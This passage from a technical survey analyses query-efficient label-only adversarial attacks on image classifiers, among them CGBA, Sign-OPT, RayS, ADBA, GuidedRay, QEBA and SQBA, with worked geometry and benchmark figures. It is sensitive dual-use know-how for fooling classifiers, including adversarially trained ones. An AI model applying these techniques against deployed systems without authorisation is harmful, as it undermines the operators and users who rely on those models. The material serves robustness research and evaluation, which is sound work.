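*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) proves that, on a flat boundary, HopSkipJumpAttack's move along the estimated normal is not the best move of its length. The possible endpoints of a move of length R from x_b form a hemisphere on the misclassified side. The best endpoint to bisect from is where a line from x is tangent to this hemisphere, provided that the hemisphere is too small to reach the boundary point nearest x.

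In the linear example with R = 1 and the exact normal, HopSkipJumpAttack moves from (1/3, 1) to (−0.27, 0.2), and bisection then gives a boundary point at distance 1.20. Bisecting from the tangent point (0.93, 0.2) instead gives a distance of 1.04.

Calculating the tangent point takes no queries, so an iteration uses about as many as in HopSkipJumpAttack, for a batch of probes and a bisection. If the boundary curves, the tangent point may still have the original label. The attack then has to use a smaller hemisphere, which gives a smaller turn.

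The gain in practice is small. Reza and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries. In untargeted attacks, the median was 3.77 for Tangent Attack and 3.76 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In targeted attacks, it was 31.9 for Tangent Attack and 34.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack. One reason may be that HopSkipJumpAttack's move is sometimes already close to the best in its plane. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.02, its move from 50 to 35.4 reached the nearest boundary point in the plane.

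### CGBA and CGBA-H

CGBA, which Reza and colleagues introduced, searches the same circle as SurFree, but in a plane set by an estimate of the boundary's normal. Iteration t uses 30√t queries to estimate the normal. The attack then turns towards the estimated normal by 45 degrees, 67.5 degrees and so on until the original label returns, and bisects the angle to find the boundary. At a distance of 10, the bisection takes about 17 queries, so the first iteration uses roughly 50 queries in total and the hundredth more than 300.

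The semicircle search works with a much less accurate estimate of the normal than GeoDA's search needs. In the same example, searching from x along the estimated normal would reach the boundary at a distance of 50, which is no gain, while searching along the semicircle reaches it at 35.4.

The cosine formula also suggests why CGBA beats SurFree. On a flat boundary, fully searching k random planes gains as much as an estimate with a cosine of √(k/d), while k probes give a cosine of about √(0.64k/d). Searching one random plane therefore gains as much as about 1.6 probes, but it usually takes several queries. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, CGBA's median was 6.03 and SurFree's was 8.44.

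The semicircle also works on some curved boundaries. Reza and colleagues analyse a parabola, y = x²/4 + 1, with the original image at (0, 0) and the misclassified region above the curve. An attack at (2, 2) is 2.83 from the original, and the nearest boundary point is (0, 1). Searching from the original along the exact normal at (2, 2) leads to (−2, 2), which is just as far away. Searching along the semicircle leads to (−0.41, 1.04), at a distance of 1.12.

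But if the misclassified region is very narrow, the semicircle leaves it almost immediately. If it leaves after turning 5 degrees, the perturbation is only 0.4% shorter. CGBA-H, the variant for strongly curved boundaries, looks for a misclassified point further along the semicircle, then bisects along the straight line from that point to x. It first tries half the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal, and keeps halving the angle until the point is misclassified. It uses the same number of probes as CGBA.

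On the parabola, CGBA-H first turns by 45 degrees to (0, 2), which is misclassified, and then bisects down to (0, 1), the true minimum. But on the flat boundary of the linear example, it reaches only 1.12 with the exact normal, while CGBA reaches 1.

CGBA and CGBA-H differ mainly in targeted attacks, where the region with the target label is usually narrow. After 5,000 queries in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median perturbation was 41.7 for CGBA and 21.8 for CGBA-H. In untargeted attacks, CGBA's was slightly smaller, at 1.44 against 1.51. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so its target regions are wider, and CGBA did slightly better there even in targeted attacks once it had enough queries.

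Reza and colleagues also found a way to start a targeted attack closer to the original image. They take 50 images of the target class and test the direction toward each new one with a single query at the best distance so far, bisecting only if that query succeeds. This cut the starting distance from around 85 to less than 55 and took about 110 extra queries.

### How far the estimated normals are off

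In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) measured how accurate CGBA's normals are within the plane. On a CIFAR-10 network, Sun estimated the normal in the usual way, then again with 100 probes confined to the plane. The two estimates differed by about 48 degrees when the first iteration used 10 probes, 40 degrees with the usual 30, and 38 degrees with 40.

Errors of this size are expected because, in high dimensions, the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the current direction, while the true normal within the plane leans towards that direction. In the example with a cosine of 0.02, the estimate and the true normal are 45 degrees apart. The estimate is still useful for choosing the plane, but an attack shouldn't rely on its angle within the plane.

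Sun's attack, CDBA, therefore estimates the boundary's shape from boundary points. It uses CGBA's semicircle to find a second boundary point and assumes that the boundary between the two is an arc of a circle. The point on the arc nearest the original input depends on the arc's curvature, so the candidates for that point form a curve. Bisecting along this curve gives a closer boundary point and an estimate of the curvature.

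The second search makes each iteration use more queries than an iteration of CGBA. To save queries, CDBA stops the first search early and tests one point on the curve. If that point has the original label, the attack goes back to the semicircle. Following the curve all the way sometimes led to a poor local minimum, so Sun shortened the turn to 75%.

In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, CDBA improved only slightly on CGBA-H, with a mean distance after 1,000 queries of 62.8 compared with 63.9. The curvature estimates are more informative. Boundaries were more curved in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, which fits the choice of CGBA-H for targeted attacks and CGBA for untargeted ones. They were also flatter on adversarially trained classifiers than on ordinary ones.

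### TtBA

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) mixes the current direction with the estimated normal, giving the normal a weight k. As k grows, the distance to the boundary along the mixed direction first falls and then rises. The attack bisects to find k_bridge, the weight at which this distance returns to its value in the current direction, and then uses two-thirds of that weight.

On a flat boundary, the nearest point in the plane would lie exactly halfway in angle between the two equally distant directions. The two-thirds rule is an observation about weights and does not follow from flatness, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as near-optimal. Each iteration needs probes to estimate the normal, a bisection to find k_bridge, and a search for the boundary in the new direction. Each step of the k_bridge bisection can use a single query at the current distance.

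The rule works only if the boundary moves away again as k increases. If the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, this never happens, so k_bridge doesn't exist. A strongly curved boundary can also trap the attack at a local minimum, which TtBA includes a step to detect and escape.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, move CGBA's search into the code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. If z₀ is the original image's code and G is the part that reconstructs images, each query for a new code z is

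x + G(z) − G(z₀), clipped to the pixel range.

Adding only the difference between two reconstructions keeps most of the autoencoder's errors out of the image. Each iteration uses as many probes as CGBA, plus a bisection along a semicircle in code space.

Khine and colleagues argue that using differences doubles the number of dimensions available to the search. But their theorem gives only an upper limit for differences between all pairs of codes. In an attack on one image, z₀ is fixed, so the search has no more dimensions than the code.

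The reported improvements are large, but some come from comparison with a weak baseline. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on ImageNet after 10,000 queries, using CGBA for untargeted attacks and CGBA-H for targeted ones.

| Test | CGBA or CGBA-H, Reza and colleagues | CGBA or CGBA-H, Khine and colleagues | Latent Geometric Chords |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 0.86 | 5.32 | 1.77 |
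| ResNet-50, targeted | 9.47 | 50.85 | 11.16 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Vision transformer, targeted | 8.84 | 8.46 | 5.63 |

On ResNet-50, the baseline did five to six times worse than in the tests by Reza and colleagues, whose results were also better than the new attack's. The two sets of baseline results agree much better on the vision transformer, where the new attack's targeted perturbations were a third smaller than the baseline's but its untargeted ones were twice as large.

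The semicircle guarantees a smaller change to the code, but the decoder is not linear, so the change to the image can still grow. The autoencoder also limits which perturbations the attack can produce. This limit may be why the untargeted attack on the transformer found smaller perturbations than CGBA after 1,000 queries (8.85 against 10.10) but larger ones by 2,500.

Khine and colleagues also tried CGBA-H's search in code space. In targeted attacks, it did worse than the plain semicircular search, though it usually does better in pixel space. Target regions may therefore be less narrow in code space.

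## With labels only: searching over directions

HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA keep a point on the boundary and move it closer to the original image. Another group of label-only attacks keeps only a direction θ from the original image x and judges it by its ray distance:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

The smallest perturbation lies along the direction with the smallest ray distance, g. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this formulation. A label gives an attack no slope to follow, but g usually changes a little whenever the direction does, and this can be true even for models without gradients. The paper's attack on a classifier made of decision trees reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.61 on handwritten digits in about 5,000 queries.

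In the linear example, turning from the direction (−1, 0) to (−0.6, −0.8), which lies along the normal, reduces the ray distance from 5/3 to 1. A ray along which the score rises never reaches the boundary, so its ray distance is infinite. On a network, the ray distance can also jump when a slight turn makes the ray miss a narrow misclassified region whose edge it had barely crossed.

### OPT: a bisection for every probe

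OPT, the attack from the same paper, estimates the slope of g by measuring ray distances. It draws a random direction u and computes

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u, with β = 0.005.

It averages this over 20 random directions, then changes θ to reduce the distance, trying several step sizes.

Suppose θ is (−1, 0) in the linear example and u is (0, −1). Moving to the new direction, (−1, −0.005), reduces the ray distance from 1.6667 to 1.6557. Dividing this change of −0.011 by the step of 0.005 gives a slope of −2.2. An error of 0.01 in one of the distances would change the slope by 2, so OPT has to measure both very precisely.

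The search saves some queries by starting from the old distance. The first query, at 1.6667 in the new direction, gets a wrong label, so the boundary must be nearer. The second, 1% closer at 1.65, gets the original label. Eight more queries, each halving the interval that contains the boundary, locate it to within 0.0001. This probe takes ten queries, so 20 similar probes take about 200.

Cheng and colleagues proved that if g is smooth and the bisections are precise enough, OPT needs at most on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring the average squared slope down to δ². When the slope is small, small turns hardly help, but a much better direction may exist elsewhere.

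### Sign-OPT: one query per probe

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that a single query shows whether a probe is better or worse. The attack tests the new direction at the old distance. If the label is wrong there, the boundary is closer in that direction, and if the label is the original one, it is further away. (A ray that crosses the boundary several times can break this rule.)

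In the example, the attack queries the point at distance 1.6667 from (2, 1) in the direction (−1, −0.005). The score there is −0.033, so the label is "negative" and the new direction is better, but the query doesn't show by how much.

Sign-OPT adds up 200 random directions, weighting each by +1 if it lengthens the ray distance and −1 if it shortens it. It then moves θ against this sum. For about 200 queries, a tester can therefore have 20 measured slopes or 200 signs. The cosine formulas from the earlier sections show which is worth more:

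| | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per iteration | 20 | 200 |
| Queries per probe | about 10 | 1 |
| Queries for the estimate | about 200 | 200 |
| Typical cosine, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Typical cosine, ImageNet | 0.012 | 0.029 |

Both attacks also use queries to choose a step size and measure the new ray distance. With 200 probes, OPT's estimate would be about 25% better than Sign-OPT's but would take around 2,000 queries.

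The savings also appear in the attacks' results. These are average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

OPT was barely better than Boundary Attack after 30,000 queries, so most of Sign-OPT's gain came from using fewer queries per probe, not from the switch to ray distances. Sign-OPT had no clear advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack, which also adds up directions by sign. Cheng and colleagues found that HopSkipJumpAttack improved slightly faster at first and that Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

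They also tried combining the signs more carefully, by looking for the shortest vector that agrees with all 200. This did about as well as the plain sum, probably because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the two methods give the same answer for perpendicular directions of equal length.

### ARS-OPT: estimating the slope further ahead

Sign-OPT discards each estimate after using it. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARS-OPT, which adds a form of momentum called Nesterov acceleration. ARS-OPT keeps two vectors, the current direction θ and a second vector m that accumulates past updates. Both start at the same point. Each iteration has three steps.

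1. Mix the two vectors into a lookahead direction, θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. Estimate the gradient of the ray distance at θ̃ in two versions, g₁ and g₂.
3. Update both vectors: θ becomes θ̃ − g₁/L̂, and m becomes m − (ζ/α)g₂.

Here L̂ is an upper estimate of how quickly the gradient can change, and ζ and α come from the convergence proof.

For step 2, the attack first bisects to find the ray distance at θ̃. It then combines one-query probes into a direction v, as Sign-OPT does, and measures the slope along v with a second bisection. The first estimate, g₁, is that slope times v. This is the part of the true gradient along v, and it is too short on average. The second estimate, g₂, is g₁ divided by the expected squared cosine between v and the gradient, which comes from the cosine formula. g₂ is correct on average, though any single g₂ can be far off.

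In the linear example, the true gradient of the ray distance at θ = (−1, 0) is (0, 2.22). With a single probe along (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 1.78 and g₁ is (1.07, 1.42). With a single probe along (0.8, −0.6), g₁ is (−1.07, 0.80). The average of these two estimates is (0, 1.11), half the true gradient. For one probe in two dimensions, the expected squared cosine is 1/2, so g₂ is twice g₁, and its average over the two probes equals the true gradient.

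On ImageNet with 200 probes, g₂ is about 1,200 times as long as g₁. The attack uses g₁, the safer estimate, to move θ, and uses g₂ to build up m, with a small multiplier to limit its effect. A variant, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models to the probes.

### What the faster rate leaves unproved

Xu and colleagues proved that, for a smooth convex objective, the expected gap between the ray distance and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations. For Sign-OPT, they proved a rate of (ln T)/T. Reducing the gap to a hundredth of its size takes about ten times as many iterations at the first rate and more than a hundred times as many at the second.

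The ray distance is not convex, even for a linear classifier. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. In the linear example, the ray distance is 1 for the direction (−0.03, −0.04) and 1.667 for (−1, 0), so the average is 1.333. Halfway between them, at (−0.515, −0.02), the ray distance is 1.586, which is above that average.

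By definition, making θ longer or shorter doesn't change the ray distance, and no continuous function with this property can be convex over all directions unless it is constant. The theorem may still be a fair guide near a good direction. For a flat boundary, the ray distance is bowl-shaped if the component of θ along the normal stays fixed. But for a network's curved boundary, the ray distance can have many such bowls, and the theorem doesn't show that the attack finds the deepest one.

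Two other gaps matter in practice. The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm, and the code only approximates some of its quantities. The rate also takes a long time to show. For one natural choice of settings (the constant γ₀ in the proof equal to L̂), the bound shrinks as

1 / (1 + aT/2)²,

where a is the expected squared cosine. Fifty iterations with 200 probes each use 10,000 queries. By then the bound has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value on CIFAR-10, but by only 4% on ImageNet.

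So the theorem can't explain much of what happens on ImageNet within ordinary query budgets. The measured results there are mixed. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, ARS-OPT did better than Sign-OPT on a Swin transformer (7.21 against 9.90) but slightly worse on Inception-v4 (9.30 against 8.79).

Sign-OPT's original theorem assumes smoothness and some conditions on the noise, but not convexity. It is weaker in that its bound on the slope has a term proportional to d/√Q that more iterations don't reduce, where Q is the number of probes per iteration.

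### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

For ℓ∞ attacks, a tester can search only sign directions, which point to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. Moving a distance r along one changes every coordinate by r, so the ray distance in ℓ∞ is r.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches over directions by flipping the signs of ever smaller blocks of entries, as SignHunter does with scores. It keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary along the new direction.

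Take an image with eight coordinates and the score difference

S = −1 + w·δ, with slopes w = (3, 2, 1, 2, −4, −3, −2, 3).

Along a sign direction s, the label changes at r = 1/(w·s), provided that w·s is positive. The absolute slopes add up to 20, so the smallest possible distance is 1/20 = 0.05. With all signs positive, w·s is 2 and the ray distance is 0.5. RayS then makes these flips:

| Coordinates flipped | w·s after the flip | Ray distance | Result |
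|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −2 | None | Undo |
| 1–4 | −14 | None | Undo |
| 5–8 | 14 | 0.071 | Keep |
| 1–2 | 4 | 0.25 | Undo |
| 3–4 | 8 | 0.125 | Undo |
| 5–6 | 0 | None | Undo |
| 7–8 | 16 | 0.0625 | Keep |
| 7 | 20 | 0.05 | Keep |

The other seven single flips all make the distance longer. RayS therefore tries 15 flips and keeps three.

Bisecting for all 15 flips would take about 150 queries. RayS avoids most of them with the same one-query test as Sign-OPT. It queries the new direction at the best distance so far and drops the flip if the label is still the original one. Only the three successful flips need a bisection, so the 15 flips take about 37 queries in total when distances are measured to within 0.001.

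Chen and Gu proved that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. For a linear score, that direction is the best one overall. On a curved boundary it may not be. The earlier curved example,

S(a, b) = 2a + b − 3ab − 1,

has its shortest sign direction at (1, −1), with a ray distance of 0.434. Starting from (1, 1), RayS first flips both signs, which leads nowhere, and then flips the first, which gives (−1, 1) and a ray distance of 0.768. Flipping either sign from there gives a direction that never reaches the boundary, so the attack is stuck.

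RayS did well on ordinary networks despite local optima of this kind. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.8% of images and used 574 queries on average. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJumpAttack on 19.9%. Sign-OPT was designed mainly for ℓ2, which explains some of the gap. On CIFAR-10, RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack had almost the same success rate, but RayS used about a fifth fewer queries.

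RayS also showed that some classifiers were less robust than they had seemed. Chen and Gu attacked five CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255, with up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives accuracy under attack. Both versions of PGD used 100 steps.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
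| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two models, RayS came within a few points of attacks that use far more information about the model. On the other three, it was much stronger than any of them, even though it used only labels. Chen and Gu suggest that the losses used in the other attacks are misleading on these three models. RayS compares distances to the decision boundary, so a misleading loss can't affect it.

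### ADBA: comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS still bisects whenever a flip passes the one-query test. Early in an attack, this precision is mostly wasted because the direction will soon change again. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this waste by testing two flips at a time and looking for a radius at which exactly one of them changes the label.

Suppose the current radius is 0.4 and the two new directions have ray distances of 0.32 and 0.23, which the tester doesn't know. Both directions give a wrong label at 0.4 and the original label at 0.2. At 0.3, only the second gives a wrong label, so its distance is shorter. ADBA adopts it and records 0.3 as its radius. This takes six queries, while RayS would need about 20 to measure both distances to within 0.001. If neither direction gives a wrong label at the current radius, ADBA drops both after two queries.

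Comparing two directions should take about four queries on average. Suppose that a share p of directions have ray distances below the test radius and that the two directions are independent. The chance that exactly one of them gets a wrong label is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. The best radius to test is therefore the median ray distance, and the comparison then takes an average of two rounds, with two queries in each. The ADBA-md version chooses its test radii this way, using a curve fitted to ray distances from earlier attacks, while plain ADBA uses the midpoint of the remaining interval.

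Across six ImageNet networks, plain ADBA averaged 4.3 to 4.8 queries per iteration and ADBA-md 3.4 to 3.9. The match with theory is partly luck. Each of the two directions differs from their shared parent by one block, so their ray distances are unlikely to be independent, and similar distances take more queries to tell apart. But the calculation leaves out pairs that ADBA drops after two queries, which lower the measured averages.

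ADBA's shortcut can replace a better direction with a worse one. In the example, the recorded radius of 0.4 was only an upper limit for the old direction. Its true ray distance might have been 0.22, which would have made it better than the new direction. Wang and colleagues considered checking for this, but found that the check doubled the number of queries and hardly improved the result.

With a radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images for every network. Its average query count was 42% to 65% of RayS's. On ResNet-50, for instance, it averaged 686 queries, compared with 1,244 for RayS. The attack suits tests at a fixed radius, where it can stop as soon as the recorded radius is small enough. A tester who wants to measure distances should bisect along the final direction, since the recorded radius can be too large.

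### DPAttack: a better start and better blocks

RayS and ADBA both start with all signs positive, whatever the image, and both divide the image into equal blocks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which changes both choices.

DPAttack chooses its starting direction without querying the classifier. It divides the original image into small blocks and uses a discrete cosine transform to describe each one as a mixture of coarse and fine waves. It then builds a probability distribution from the strengths of these waves and from what is known about which frequencies networks are sensitive to. It draws a random set of waves from this distribution and converts them back into a pattern over the image, which serves as the starting direction. Liu and colleagues prove that this direction has a higher expected cosine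 similarity with the signs of the true gradient than a random start.

The resulting pattern has patches within which the signs agree. Equal blocks can cut across these patches and group coordinates that need to change with ones that don't. In the eight-coordinate example, only coordinate 8 had the wrong sign after RayS flipped coordinates 5–8. Flipping it alone would have raised w·s from 14 to 20, the maximum. But RayS had to flip 7 and 8 together, which gained 6 from coordinate 8 and lost 4 from coordinate 7, and it corrected coordinate 7 only in the next round. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. DPAttack reduces it by choosing blocks that keep the patches of its starting pattern intact, which also leaves fewer blocks to test.

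Their theory compares this kind of search with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. The first theorem concerns sign directions drawn at random. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ, it is enough to draw

m ≥ −ln(δ) · e^(Cdζ²)

of them, where C is a constant of at least 1. With C = 1, an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 takes about 15 trillion draws. By the cosine formula, the weighted sum in HopSkipJumpAttack reaches 0.1 with about 48 probes. Blind sampling is therefore hopeless, and the theorem can't account for the few hundred queries that RayS typically needs.

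A second theorem, on the search by blocks, shows that RayS approaches the signs of the gradient and that the remaining error depends on how often the attack chooses the wrong blocks. This is a reason to choose blocks carefully. But even with unlimited queries, the theory guarantees only a result comparable to FGSM, a weak attack on adversarially trained classifiers.

Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack had higher success rates and needed fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions. The tests included ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers as well as CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The advantage was largest when few queries were allowed, as expected from an attack that improves the starting point.

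### GuidedRay: reaching the target class

Sign directions are much less useful in targeted attacks. Almost any large change to an image gives it some wrong label, but very few changes give it one chosen label out of a thousand. If the ray never passes through the target class, its ray distance is infinite, so the attack has no finite distance to reduce.

HopSkipJumpAttack avoids this problem by starting at an image of the target class. An attack restricted to sign directions can't do the same, because it has to change every pixel by the same amount. If it takes the direction from the original image to the target image and keeps only the signs, the ray usually misses both the target image and its class.

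In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed sign directions outwards from 5,000 images in each dataset and queried 200 points along each ray. The table shows how many rays reached the target class.

| Dataset | Direction from a target-class image | Direction from an image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | 10.1% | 0.5% |

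On ImageNet, a target-class image made success about 20 times as likely, though nine out of ten rays still failed.

GuidedRay therefore tries many directions before shortening the perturbation along any of them. It takes a target-class image and adds noise, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, then keeps the signs of the difference from the original image. It queries each candidate once, with the perturbation scaled to the same ℓ2 length as the full difference between the two images. If that difference is (0.3, −0.4), its length is 0.5, and the attack tests (0.354, −0.354). Once a candidate gets the target label, GuidedRay bisects along its ray and continues with the block flips of RayS.

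A more varied set of candidate directions is more likely to contain one that reaches the target class. On CIFAR-10, 73% of the least varied sets of 200 directions did, compared with 98% of the most varied. On ImageNet, 55% of the varied sets did. If each direction independently had a 10% chance of success, almost every set of 200 would contain a successful one, so some pairs of image and target class must be much harder than others. For the hard pairs, more variations of the same target image may not help, but a different target image might.

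The success rates with more target images support this. With 5,000 queries on ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images when it had one target image, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with thirty.

With one target image and 5,000 queries, the success rates were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, radius 0.03 | CIFAR-100, radius 0.03 | ImageNet, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
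| BounceAttack (2024) | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet radius is almost 13 times the usual 4/255, so those perturbations would be easy to see. The ImageNet results therefore provide little evidence about targeted attacks with small perturbations.

The results do support the idea that finding a direction is the main difficulty for this kind of attack. In a separate test with up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a usable direction for 42.0% of ImageNet images, and the full attack succeeded on nearly as many, 40.2%. RayS found no usable directions. Giving RayS a single direction from a target-class image improved it only modestly on CIFAR-100, so most of GuidedRay's gain there came from trying many candidates.

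Yuan and colleagues report that the one-query test accepted 47.2% of the directions taken directly from target-class images on ImageNet. This doesn't fit the paper's other figures, because searching along the whole ray found the target class for only 10.1% of those directions. The search kept pixels within their valid range and the test's formula doesn't, which may account for some of the difference. The 10.1% figure is easier to reconcile with the 42.0% of images for which GuidedRay found a direction after many tries.

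Adversarially trained classifiers remained hard to attack. On two such CIFAR-10 models, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images with 5,000 queries, and no other attack in the comparison exceeded 1.3%. GuidedRay's new start helped much less in untargeted attacks, where reaching a wrong label is easy. With 1,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 28.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23.0% for RayS, and both succeeded on 67.6% of ImageNet images.

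## Saving queries with smaller search spaces and substitute models

A hundred probes cover too little of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions to give a good estimate of the normal. A tester can improve the estimate by drawing the probes from a smaller space, or by adding a guess based on a substitute model that the tester owns and can compute gradients for. Most label-only attacks can use either method.

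### Probing a smaller space

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, changed one step of HopSkipJumpAttack. They draw each probe from a subspace with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number, and tried three ways of choosing it:

- **Upscaled noise:** draw a random 56 × 56 colour image and enlarge it to 224 × 224.
- **Low frequencies:** mix slow waves at random and leave out the fast ones.
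- **Learned components:** compute gradients on five other networks for 280,000 images, then keep the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation.

Let ρ be the length of the part of the unit normal that lies in the subspace. The cosine formula for q probes then applies with the subspace's dimension n in place of d, multiplied by ρ:

γ ≈ ρ · √((2(q − 1)/π + 1) / n).

With 100 probes, the typical cosine is 0.02 in the full space and 0.08 in the subspace if ρ is 1. Reaching 0.08 in the full space would take about 1,600 probes. Li and colleagues report a ρ of 0.5 for a subspace of this size and put the cosine at about 0.06, but the formula gives 0.04. Reaching 0.04 in the full space would still take about 400 probes.

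The gain disappears at ρ = 1/4. A random subspace of this size has a ρ of about 1/4, so shrinking the space doesn't help unless the subspace suits the classifier. Smooth subspaces suit image classifiers because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. They would work poorly for a table of unrelated measurements, or for a classifier that depends on fine texture. Learned components can fail if the reference gradients don't represent the target's. In Li and colleagues' tests, learned components did no better than the simpler subspaces, perhaps because 280,000 gradients are too few for so many dimensions.

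A subspace also limits long runs, because extra probes improve the estimate only inside it, so the cosine can't exceed ρ. On a flat boundary, the smallest perturbation within the subspace is 1/ρ times as long as the true minimum, or twice as long at ρ = 0.5. A tester with many queries could start in the subspace and finish in the full space.

Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack reached an ℓ2 distance of 12.3 or less on 16% of image pairs, while the three QEBA versions did so on 36% to 42%. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack was within 3.9 on 28% of pairs and the QEBA versions on 66% to 70%. The test used only 50 pairs, too few to tell which QEBA version's subspace is best.

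Smooth noise helps even an attack that doesn't estimate the normal to the decision boundary. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) guessed perturbations at random and reduced the radius after each success. With 1,000 guesses per image against five robust models from a competition, the median ℓ2 distance was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with smooth noise.

### Biased Boundary Attack

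Brunner and colleagues then added three biases to the random sideways moves of Boundary Attack. The first is smooth noise, and the second is a mask that makes larger changes where the current image differs most from the original, since changes to pixels that already match will have to be undone later.

The third bias comes from a substitute model. The attack computes the substitute's gradient at a point slightly closer to the original image, removes the part that points along the line to the original, and mixes the rest with the random move:

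move = (1 − w) · random direction + w · substitute's direction.

Both directions have length 1. Brunner and colleagues recommend a w of at most 0.5. If w is 0.5 and the substitute's direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the true normal, the mixed move has a cosine of about 0.035, compared with 0.002 for a typical random move on ImageNet. If the substitute's cosine is −0.05, nearly every mixed move goes in the wrong direction.

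They tested every combination of the three biases in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with 1,000 images. The table shows how often the attack came within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89 in 15,000 queries.

| Other biases | Without substitute | With substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 38% |
| Mask | 44% | 49% |
| Smooth noise | 57% | 60% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 80% | 85% |

The substitute added only 3 to 5 points, but at 10,000 queries the version with all three biases was 3 points behind the one without the substitute. This substitute was a poor match for the target, since perturbations made for it with PGD fooled the target on only 9% of images.

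A substitute helped much more against the competition's robust models. With 1,000 queries, smooth noise cut the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding substitute gradients cut it to 9.5. One of the two substitutes there was adversarially trained, as most of the leading target models probably were.

### SQBA

Biased Boundary Attack gives the substitute model a fixed weight throughout. SQBA, from *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024), relies on the substitute alone at first and switches to random probes when progress stalls.

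SQBA first moves from the original image along the signs of the substitute's gradient there, then uses bisection to find the target's decision boundary. It then needs to move sideways, because moving along the current perturbation only changes its length. Park and colleagues found that the substitute's gradient is nearly parallel to the perturbation close to the original image, but nearly perpendicular from about a fifth of the way along it. SQBA therefore computes several gradients beyond that point, tests them on the target, and follows the one that leads closest to the original image while keeping the wrong label.

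When the useful step along these gradients becomes very short, SQBA switches to HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate with about a tenth as many probes.

Park and colleagues report that SQBA succeeds about five times as often as other label-only attacks, especially with 100 or 250 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100 queries for its first estimate, so with so few queries, much of the difference must come from SQBA's better starting point.

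### Prior-OPT: a gradient for the ray distance

Ma and colleagues built Prior-OPT on Sign-OPT's search over directions. Prior-OPT measures how useful the substitute's guess is before weighting it. The ideal guess would be the gradient of the substitute's own ray distance, but bisection finds that distance through a series of yes-or-no tests, which a backward pass can't differentiate.

Prior-OPT gets around this by bisecting on the substitute to find its boundary distance λ₀ in the current direction θ. It then holds λ₀ fixed and differentiates h, the correct class's lead over its best rival at that boundary point. If a small turn increases the lead there, the new ray has to go further to reach the boundary. The two gradients are therefore proportional:

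∇g(θ) = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ).

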